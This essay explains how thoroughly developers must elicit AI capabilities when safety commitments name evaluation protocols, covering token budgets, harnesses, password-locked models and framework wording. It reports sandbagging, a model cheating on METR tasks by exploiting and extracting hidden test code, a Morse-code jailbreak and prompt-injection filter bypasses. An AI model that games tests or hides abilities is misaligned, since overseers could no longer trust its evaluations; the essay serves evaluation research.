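# How thorough capability elicitation must be when a safety commitment names an evaluation protocol

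## Safety commitments, evaluation protocols and capability elicitation

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a test, for example by rewording instructions, supplying tools, allowing repeated attempts, using more computing power or training the model further. AI developers and governments have made safety commitments that tie certain safeguards to what a model can do, which they learn largely through testing. A weak test can leave a safeguard off when a stronger test would have shown it was needed. Some of these commitments also name the test, which raises the question of whether a developer can meet the commitment by running that test as written or must examine the model more thoroughly.

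Most such commitments take the form described in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. His example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, whose developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. (Karnofsky worked on the idea from 2023 and is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it.) The first company policies of this kind appeared in late 2023. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed ones, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write something similar. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these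 policies as nested if-then commitments whose real-world effectiveness remains largely untested.

According to Karnofsky, part of the appeal is that people who disagree about AI can sign the same text. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon also expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect the commitment to require little more than the evaluations. The agreement therefore depends heavily on those evaluations, since nothing else in the text determines when the safeguards start.

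### From a threshold to a test

The "if" half of the commitment contains a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the commitment requires safeguards or a halt. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire. His example involves a malicious actor who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

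Testers cannot directly measure the ability named in the threshold, because the experiment would require people to make and release weapons, so they use substitutes. They can have volunteers carry out laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless organism. They can have novices put their questions to a human expert in place of the model, then turn the transcripts into automated questions for a model. They can also quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which is quick and cheap. Karnofsky reports that this was the most common approach in 2024. This last kind of test is a proxy evaluation, meaning that it measures something easier to measure than the ability in the threshold.

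The reasoning for using a simpler test is sound, within limits. Answering questions about virology is easier than coaching a stranger through months of laboratory work, so a model that fails at the first will presumably fail at the second. The developer then needs a cutoff score below which it treats the model as safely short of the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, describes human expert performance as one common choice. If a novice using the model does well below expert level on the key technical tasks, the developer can take that as evidence that a barrier to the attack remains. According to the report, choosing the level is among the hardest parts of the exercise, and developers rely on expert judgement where direct evidence is thin. Many leave a safety margin between the measured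 score and the threshold to allow for abilities that the test missed.

An evaluation protocol is a written procedure that sets in advance which tests the developer runs, on which version of the model, with what tools and budget, and how it scores the results. METR, a nonprofit that designs tests of dangerous capabilities, published an example in March 2024. One difficulty METR (2024) listed is that testers can easily get a misleading result without deliberate effort at elicitation. Even after some effort, it added, much stronger abilities might still emerge under different circumstances.

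A model's failure on an easy test is reassuring about a hard task only if the model failed because it lacks the ability. It may instead have failed because it received garbled instructions.

### The means of elicitation

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation experiments in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* as attempts to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. The means, in roughly rising order of effort:

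- Prompting: the tester rewords the task, adds worked examples, or instructs the model to break the problem into steps before it answers.
- Tools and a harness: the tester surrounds the model with software (the harness, also called a scaffold) that supplies tools, memory and instructions, for instance a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access.
- Repeated attempts: the model tries the same task many times, and the tester either counts any success or picks the best answer.
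- Larger budgets: the tester lets the model produce more text, reason for longer and take more steps before time runs out.
- A helpful-only model: the developer tests a version trained without refusals, so that a refusal does not pass for an inability.
- Task-specific training: the developer trains the model further on problems like those in the test.

Repeated attempts are the easiest of these to quantify. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is its probability of success on a single attempt. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 64% chance over twenty. Which figure matters depends on the danger. An intruder knows at once whether a break-in worked and can discard the failures, so the 64% figure applies. Someone following a laboratory recipe may be unable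 to tell the good answer from the bad ones, in which case the 5% figure is more relevant.

The order of the list is rough and depends on who is testing. A developer often has a helpful-only version already, while an outside tester has to be given one. The essay *model evals for dangerous capabilities* treats helpful-only access as the minimum developers should offer outside evaluators, and lists training on similar tasks as a "bonus".

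METR's guidelines (2024) base the amount of further elicitation on the kinds of failure that remain after some basic work. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix would remove it and would work on nearly any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, or an answer that the model submits unchecked with plenty of its budget unused. METR says testers should fix all of these or count the runs as successes. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. Testers should try in good faith to remove such failures on a practice set of tasks, then leave any that remain as failures in the final score. In a "tradeoff", which falls between the two, a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. METR said that it had not confirmed these categories by experiment and that its recommendations were informed guesses.

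There are practical reasons to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly. Someone may steal the model, or the developer may publish it, and then anyone with the skill can train it further. Even if neither happens, many members of the public will try a great many prompts. Outside evaluators may also worry that a developer has adjusted its model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

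Under-elicitation means testing a model so weakly that its score falls materially below what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's test score and the score it would get with stronger, realistic elicitation. Readers cannot infer the size of this gap from the score alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI systems, concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation setup "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

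### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A score can also mislead because it measures the wrong property. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished between a model's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them for harm. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues its own goals. The thresholds in if-then commitments likewise concern what a model can do, regardless of what it usually does.

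One philosophical account of what a system "can" do, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts, holds that a system has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The quotation marks are there because the account doesn't depend on whether a model really tries to do anything. A model can have an ability without displaying it on a given occasion, and a test records only what the model displays.

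A model's propensities affect how much of its capability an evaluation shows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested for tendencies such as risk aversion, using choices like $10 for certain or a 1% chance of $500. It found that models with similar ability but different tendencies performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways. A model inclined to give up early will score badly on long tasks that it could finish. The extreme case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

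The model that a customer uses comes with refusal training and often with filters and monitoring, so its behaviour reflects these safeguards as well as its underlying capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when a user asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. If a tester had asked in plain English, been refused, and recorded that the system could not give the instructions, they would have mistaken a refusal for a lack of ability.

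The difference is greatest for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that users can remove the safeguards from such a model by training it further, and nobody can recall the copies. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also tested versions that it had fine-tuned the way an adversary might, and reported that even these did not reach its high capability thresholds.

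An if-then commitment therefore needs one test with the safeguards off, to determine whether the model is over the threshold, and another with them on, to determine whether they are good enough. In the latter test, a team usually attacks the safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers' frameworks require a second assessment of overall risk once the safeguards are in place.

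### One clause and two readings

Suppose a developer has published this commitment: "The model will be deployed only if it scores below 50% on test suite T." T contains 100 tasks. The developer tests the version it plans to sell, which still refuses some requests, using a short prompt, no tools and one attempt per task. The model solves 38 tasks. Of its 62 failures, 14 are refusals and 10 are answers cut off by a length limit. The developer records a score of 38% and deploys the model.

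If the developer had used a helpful-only version and raised the limit, the model would have solved 16 of those 24 tasks and scored 54%. The elicitation gap is 16 points, and the cutoff falls between the two scores. The developer also could not honestly sign the declaration METR wants from testers that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

On the protocol-only reading, a developer who runs the named protocol faithfully has done all the testing the commitment requires. The parties picked suite T and the 50% mark to stand for the dangerous ability, and the developer must apply them honestly. Further testing may be wise, but the commitment does not require it. But a developer who invents results or trains the model to fail T has not run the protocol.

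On the fair-assessment reading, the commitment requires a sound judgement of what the model can do, and the named protocol is a minimum or one piece of evidence. A score of 38% that rests on refusals and truncated answers does not support such a judgement, so the developer still has testing to do. The developer cannot be required to reach certainty. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has a tripwire capability, and the *Singapore Consensus* holds that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. The developer must instead put in effort in some proportion to the question, and supporters of this reading have to say how much.

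Treating T as a minimum can lead to a different decision from treating it as one piece of evidence. Suppose the model scores 55% on T because it memorised published solutions. If T is a minimum, the developer must not deploy. If T is only evidence, the developer could try to show that the score overstates the model's ability, and the fair-assessment reading would then be the more permissive of the two.

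Much also depends on how much the clause specifies. As written, it names a suite and a cutoff but leaves open the version of the model, the tools and the number of attempts. A developer who picks the weakest option for each has made choices that the clause did not dictate. If the clause had also specified "one attempt per task, without tools, on the release version," the same developer would have complied exactly and got the same 38%. The two readings would then disagree even though the clause had settled all of these details. Real frameworks fall between these extremes, and some mention elicitation without saying how much is required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks because it listed methods such as fine-tuning and tool use but did not show that they match what an attacker would attempt.

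The answer can also vary with where the clause appears. In a voluntary promise, it depends on what the developer undertook and what its audience could reasonably take that to mean. In a statute, the relevant factors include the wording of the rest of the act, the enforcer's powers and the penalties for non-compliance. In a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the 38% has to support the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A developer could keep its promise exactly without proving that claim, or break the promise on a technicality, such as testing last week's version, even though the model is harmless.

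## How far a test score depends on the effort behind it

A model can fail at a task it is able to do, so an honestly earned test score is a lower bound on its ability, even if the tester followed the protocol faithfully. The gap between score and ability varies widely between tests. More elicitation effort added almost nothing to the score in some experiments and more than doubled it in others.

### Defining the gap

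The elicitation gap needs a budget attached to it, because with unlimited data and training a developer could teach a model to pass nearly any test. For a budget B, counted in money, computing power or staff time:

elicitation gap at B = (best score reachable within B) − (score the protocol produced)

The 16-point gap in the earlier example was for a modest budget, enough for a helpful-only version and a higher length limit. If B is large enough to run the protocol, the gap can't be negative, since the tester can always use the original method. Nobody can try every method, so a measured gap will usually be smaller than the true one.

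"Reachable" needs a limit too. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair way to test its French vocabulary, while pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. (An attacker is free to paste in a dictionary, of course, so a tester who studies misuse may want to allow more than this definition does.)

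### Repeated attempts

The easiest way to raise a score is to let the model try again. Suppose it solves a task 8% of the time. By the formula given earlier, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.08)^10, or about 57%. If a commitment's cutoff is 50%, the same model is below it with eight attempts (49%) and above it with nine (53%).

The formula describes a single task and is unreliable when a tester applies it to the average score of a whole suite. A model that scores 8% on 100 tasks might have an 8% chance on each of them. It might also solve the same eight every time and never solve the other 92, in which case its score after ten attempts is still 8%. Or it might have a 16% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, which gives about 41% after ten attempts. When tasks differ in difficulty for the model, the true figure is always lower than the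 formula's, because extra attempts are wasted on tasks that the model already solves reliably or can't solve at all.

Attempts may also not be independent, and more attempts don't help a model that repeats the same mistake. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and allowed up to 999 submissions within each run. The models rarely used close to that many. When they received no feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on three of the benchmarks (advanced mathematics, software repair and medical questions) ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers.

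The third difficulty is recognising which attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain is an overestimate, because the researchers credited a run if any of its answers was correct, whether or not anyone could have picked that answer out. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On the medical questions, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A small pilot suggested that another language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

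The essay *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, when that suits the threat, as with coding. In other cases it accepts weaker methods such as best-of-n, where the tester selects one of n answers, or self-consistency, where the tester takes the most common answer.

The formula also assumes that p stays fixed, which is unrealistic if ten attempts have to share the budget of one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs produced at least one success on 61% of tasks, compared with 42% for the long run. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, the figures were 65% and 63%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The sample included only twelve FrontierMath problems, so that result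 could easily change.

### Computing budgets

Testers usually count computing budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the same experiments, McFadyen and colleagues gave the models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. They also used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long record with a summary so that the model can keep working. These are the average gains over the top of the usual range:

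| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

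On the top two rows, the spread across models was nearly as wide as the gains themselves, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular model. The HealthBench result is a reason not to assume that a small budget always understates what a model can do, because scores hardly moved when the researchers raised the budget more than 600-fold. They caution, however, that a different harness might have done better.

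The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 account of this line of work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. A protocol that caps software tasks at 1 million tokens would therefore understate capability substantially, and by much more than one that caps them at 16 million.

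The evidence that matters most for safety commitments concerns hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests with Irregular, a security company, in which models attempted private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the 50 million limit cost around $10, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

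AISI describes a hypothetical model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If every doubling of the token limit adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 points. Under a commitment with a 20% cutoff, this model would count as safe at 10 million tokens, where it scores between 17% and 18%, and as dangerous at 14 million. Whoever sets the protocol's token limit therefore in effect decides how the model is classified, perhaps without realizing it.

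A token cap also lowers scores more on long tasks than on short ones. According to AISI, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model tested finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. Capability thresholds tend to describe long projects, so a tight budget understates most the abilities that the commitments are meant to catch. AISI has checked this relationship only in hacking and software engineering, and the results varied considerably around the trend.

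The token budget has a large effect on a model's measured time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes with a given probability. For hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, AISI estimates that the best current models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in horizons over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If a developer keeps the same budget from one model to the next, the elicitation gap may therefore grow even though the protocol hasn't changed.

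There is evidence that these gains run out. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among models from every release period it examined. It also found that the largest useful budget grows over time. That fits with AISI's remark that, until late 2025, many models stalled early on hacking tasks and extra tokens mostly added cost. A tester can look for the plateau, but one measured on last year's models is a poor guide to where newer models will level off.

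McFadyen and colleagues test whether scores are still rising at the token limit by comparing the score there with the score at half the limit. They express the difference as points gained per tenfold increase in budget and treat anything under 1 point as weak growth. A model that moves from 40% at 5 million tokens to 41% at 10 million is gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so a curve that looks almost flat can still be rising. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the tokens ran out, as were all ten models on the hacking tasks. Their scores are therefore lower bounds on what they could achieve with a larger budget, even with the same prompts and tools.

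### The harness

More spending doesn't help much if the harness wastes it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, in which the model has to work out the rules and gets credit for needing few moves. In September 2026 its organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

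Those are the best results under each harness, at different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of 36 points. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run. One run under the Standard harness cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%. A commitment that specified a generous testing budget but not the harness could still have produced a severe underestimate of the model's capability.

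OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI ran this test and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support the same conclusion.

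ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and treats performance with a provider's own features as a separate question. For a capability threshold, performance with those features is more relevant, since customers and attackers will use them if they can. Readers can easily lose track of which harness a number came from. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, still a very large improvement.

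Earlier evidence had suggested that outsiders could add much less. METR (2024) ran agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and web research. OpenAI's post-training (the work that turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions) had raised GPT-4's success rate by 26 points, from about 5% to about 30%, which METR found comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

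METR tentatively concluded that a model's abilities are hard to raise dramatically after competent training for this kind of work. But METR had only limited access to the model and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. *Frontier Lag* cites the experiment as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but METR's figures don't support so strong a claim. The Astra result is harder to reconcile with METR's tentative conclusion, at least for tasks where one of the harnesses lets the model forget what it was doing.

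UK AISI published its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 to make comparisons like these more reliable. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test material out of their practice tasks. They check for egregious failures, suitable tools and untried prompting techniques. They also record what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks. This makes a fixed protocol vulnerable, because the prompts and tools that suited one model may not suit the next.

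### Abilities hidden on purpose

It is hard to judge how well an elicitation method works on an ordinary model because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They tried several ways to recover the hidden ability without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the gap between its hidden and full performance each method closed.

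Further training worked well when the researchers had good examples to train on. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single high-quality demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, sometimes even when a different password protected them. But if the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed below the model's full ability no matter how many the researchers used. They could still recover most of the ability by rewarding good answers, if the model's initial attempts were good enough to build on.

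Good demonstrations are scarce for the most worrying abilities. A developer can easily find a correct solution to a programming exercise, but if a model can do something that no available expert can, nobody can write the demonstration. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may then be unreliable.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), detecting whether a model was hiding abilities was harder than recovering them. One team built models that concealed abilities, and another had to identify them under time pressure. The second team classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could train them. An unusually large improvement after training was a somewhat useful sign of sandbagging, but it was prone to false alarms. However, training on a single correct demonstration fully recovered the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. This is fairly good news for testers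 who only need to know what a model can do, since they can train it without first determining whether it is sandbagging. The researchers caution that real sandbagging might not behave like their imitation of it.

Models that can tell when they are being tested could in principle underperform without being trained to. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies models that hide an ability unless given a password. When the password is missing, their internal representations change as well as their answers. The paper finds that supplying the opening of a model's answer recovers part of the hidden ability without the password, demonstrations or further training.

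### Scores that are too high

All of this assumes that the model did not cheat on the tasks it is scored as passing. METR (2026) had trouble with this assumption in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one case it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

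METR's standard practice is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. None of these treatments is clearly right, because a cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

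METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It therefore did not believe that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A commitment that required only a "time horizon below 100 hours on this suite" would have been met under two ways of scoring the same runs and broken under the third.

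Leaked test items are a more familiar source of inflated scores. An audit by Balloccu and colleagues, cited in *Frontier Lag*, found that within about a year, 255 studies had exposed around 4.7 million benchmark items to the models they tested. Suppose a model solves 55 of 100 tasks but had memorised the solutions to 12 of those 55. If the tester removes those 12 tasks, as METR recommends, the score falls to 43 out of 88, or just under 49%, which is below a 50% cutoff. METR wants specific evidence of memorisation first, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution or a high score alongside nonsensical reasoning, and doesn't consider a surprisingly good result sufficient on its own.

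A developer who wants a low score has little reason to look for failures that a small fix would remove, and a strong reason to blame unwelcome successes on bugs. METR therefore sets a stricter rule for suspicious successes than for spurious failures. After a suspicious success, testers should alter and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task much easier than before. METR acknowledges that the procedure can also overstate a model's abilities if a tester mistakes a real limitation for a spurious one.

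Elicitation can inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose a model has a 48% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and a tester tries ten harnesses that make no difference to that chance. The best of the ten scores will typically be around 55%, well over a 50% cutoff. The tester can avoid this by choosing the harness on practice tasks and then running it once on tasks that played no part in the choice.

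Training can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Researchers know that a password-locked model had the ability beforehand, but with an ordinary model, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it isn't always clear whether training taught the skill or revealed it. The amount of training offers a clue. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example suggests that the ability was already present, whereas an improvement that takes a hundred thousand examples may well be new learning. The distinction matters much less for a model whose weights are public, since outsiders can do the same training.

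## What developer frameworks promise, and three disputes over their wording

Before running a test, a developer has to choose the number of attempts, the token budget and the harness, but most safety frameworks give little detail about these choices. Some name a benchmark and a cutoff, while others describe a dangerous ability and leave the tests to the developer. Anthropic once set numbers for elicitation but has since dropped fixed tests altogether. A framework's wording determines how well it supports each reading, and three companies have already clashed with critics over that wording.

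### A named benchmark with a cutoff

xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, wrote the plainest clause of this kind. Its Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025, made deployment depend on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public benchmark of 1,000 questions about honesty under pressure. As xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains, testers first put the model in a scenario that rewards lying and record its answer. They then ask for its belief in a separate setting and compare the two. An answer counts as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it:

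dishonesty rate = (questions on which the model lies) ÷ (all questions)

The honesty score is 1 minus the dishonesty rate, so a lower rate is better and xAI's limit is a maximum. A model with no consistent belief about a question can't count as lying about it, so inconsistent beliefs lower the dishonesty rate without making the model more honest.

MASK measures a propensity, whereas most of the tests discussed so far measure a capability. Effort still matters, because a tester who applies more pressure, or removes an instruction to be honest, will probably get a higher rate. xAI's clause specifies neither how much pressure to apply nor whether to include such an instruction. The company tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, the instructions it puts before every conversation, and its framework says xAI uses such instructions to tell its models not to deceive. That setting is right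 for predicting how xAI's own app will behave, but it is less informative about how the model will behave for customers who write their own instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much the instructions can matter for a related tendency. In xAI's audit, the model went along with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios and 18% of those where it acted with tools, but in 32% when the system prompt encouraged misuse.

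The framework contains one other numeric limit. xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and promised that its deployed systems would answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. According to the Grok 4.1 card, the filter meant to catch such questions missed 3% of restricted biology questions when testers asked them directly and 20% when they added a prompt injection (text designed to hijack the system). The model may still refuse questions that the filter misses, and xAI did not relate these figures to the limit. But if the limit covers hostile questioning, a 3% result from direct questioning doesn't establish that a system is under it.

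Naming a benchmark also commits the developer to whatever that benchmark measures. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. If so, xAI could stay under the limit for years and learn little about the danger the limit was meant to address.

The MASK limit lasted about ten months. xAI (2025) repeated it at the end of December in a new framework written to comply with California's SB 53. xAI (2026) then left out that limit and every other numeric cutoff from the version that took effect on June 30, 2026. xAI promises there to use "state-of-the-art" evaluations and a margin of safety, and to make the final decision "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluation methods were. This wording is much closer to the fair-assessment reading, but it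 gives outsiders no number to hold the company to. In August 2026, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (the company had by then changed the name on its cards) reported that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for knowledge useful in both research and weapons. Readers can't check this claim because the June framework doesn't give those thresholds.

### A threshold, with the tests left to the developer

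The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to two capability levels, High and Critical, in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI chooses the tests, but the framework describes how much effort they should involve. They should approximate what the adversary in the threat model could get out of the AI, using the strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Because these methods keep improving, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a "lower bound" on what may emerge in real use.

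That sentence makes it hard to apply the protocol-only reading to OpenAI's framework. A developer who accepts that its score is a lower bound can't treat a score just under the threshold as proof that the model's capability is below the threshold. It needs a safety margin or some other evidence about what stronger elicitation would add. However, the sentence doesn't specify when OpenAI can stop testing, and a company could acknowledge the lower bound in every report without doing anything more because of it.

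This wording may change. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after a swarm of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines critical capability levels and uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one. To elicit capabilities, Google DeepMind promises to equip the model with suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 3.0 of this framework among twelve published by developers, including those of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

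Google's framework also requires the company to run evaluations again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. All three disputes below appear in her article.

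If a framework names no test, the protocol-only reading needs another source for its protocol. That source could be the tests the developer selected, but then a developer could choose a weak test, run it faithfully and claim to have met its commitment, which can't be what anyone understood the promise to mean. A more plausible version counts the framework's own sentences about scaffolding, settings and refusals as part of the protocol. The two readings then differ less, because running the protocol faithfully already involves serious elicitation.

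### A set standard of elicitation

Anthropic went further in September 2023, when the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set specific numbers for this work. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two examples: devoting 1% of compute to elicitation, and leaving a sixfold buffer between the current model and the dangerous threshold. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so if a model passed, one trained with six times as much effective compute should still have been below the threshold. Anthropic also had to reassess after every fourfold increase, so a model just short of its next assessment would still have had a buffer of 1.5 times.

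An auditor with access to the company's records could check the 1% figure, whereas no one could check a phrase like "serious effort". But spending is a crude measure of elicitation, because the better of two harnesses can cost less to run, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Version 2 (October 2024) dropped both numbers. Anthropic now had to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals, so they also had to test versions without safety training. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date as research advances, and that the science could not yet support a confident figure for the buffer.

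Version 2, from October 2024, also replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the actual threshold. It also said that its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand had become impractical. The move away from fixed tests began more than a year before version 3, although version 2 still had a standard for how hard the company should try.

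With the new version, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of the old one. The list, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, is unusually helpful for comparing the two readings, because the departures went in both directions:

- The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, having used the time to improve its elicitation.
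- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks specified in the policy with others that it considered a better measure of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours".
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-n or prompting the model to reason step by step.
- In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

The first two items are breaches, or at least arguable ones, on a strict protocol-only reading (Anthropic thought the policy ambiguous about the replacement tasks). On the fair-assessment reading, they are improvements if one trusts Anthropic's explanation for them, and the missing techniques are the more serious lapse, since either can raise a score considerably with little effort. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but its list doesn't include an estimate of how much the techniques would have raised scores.

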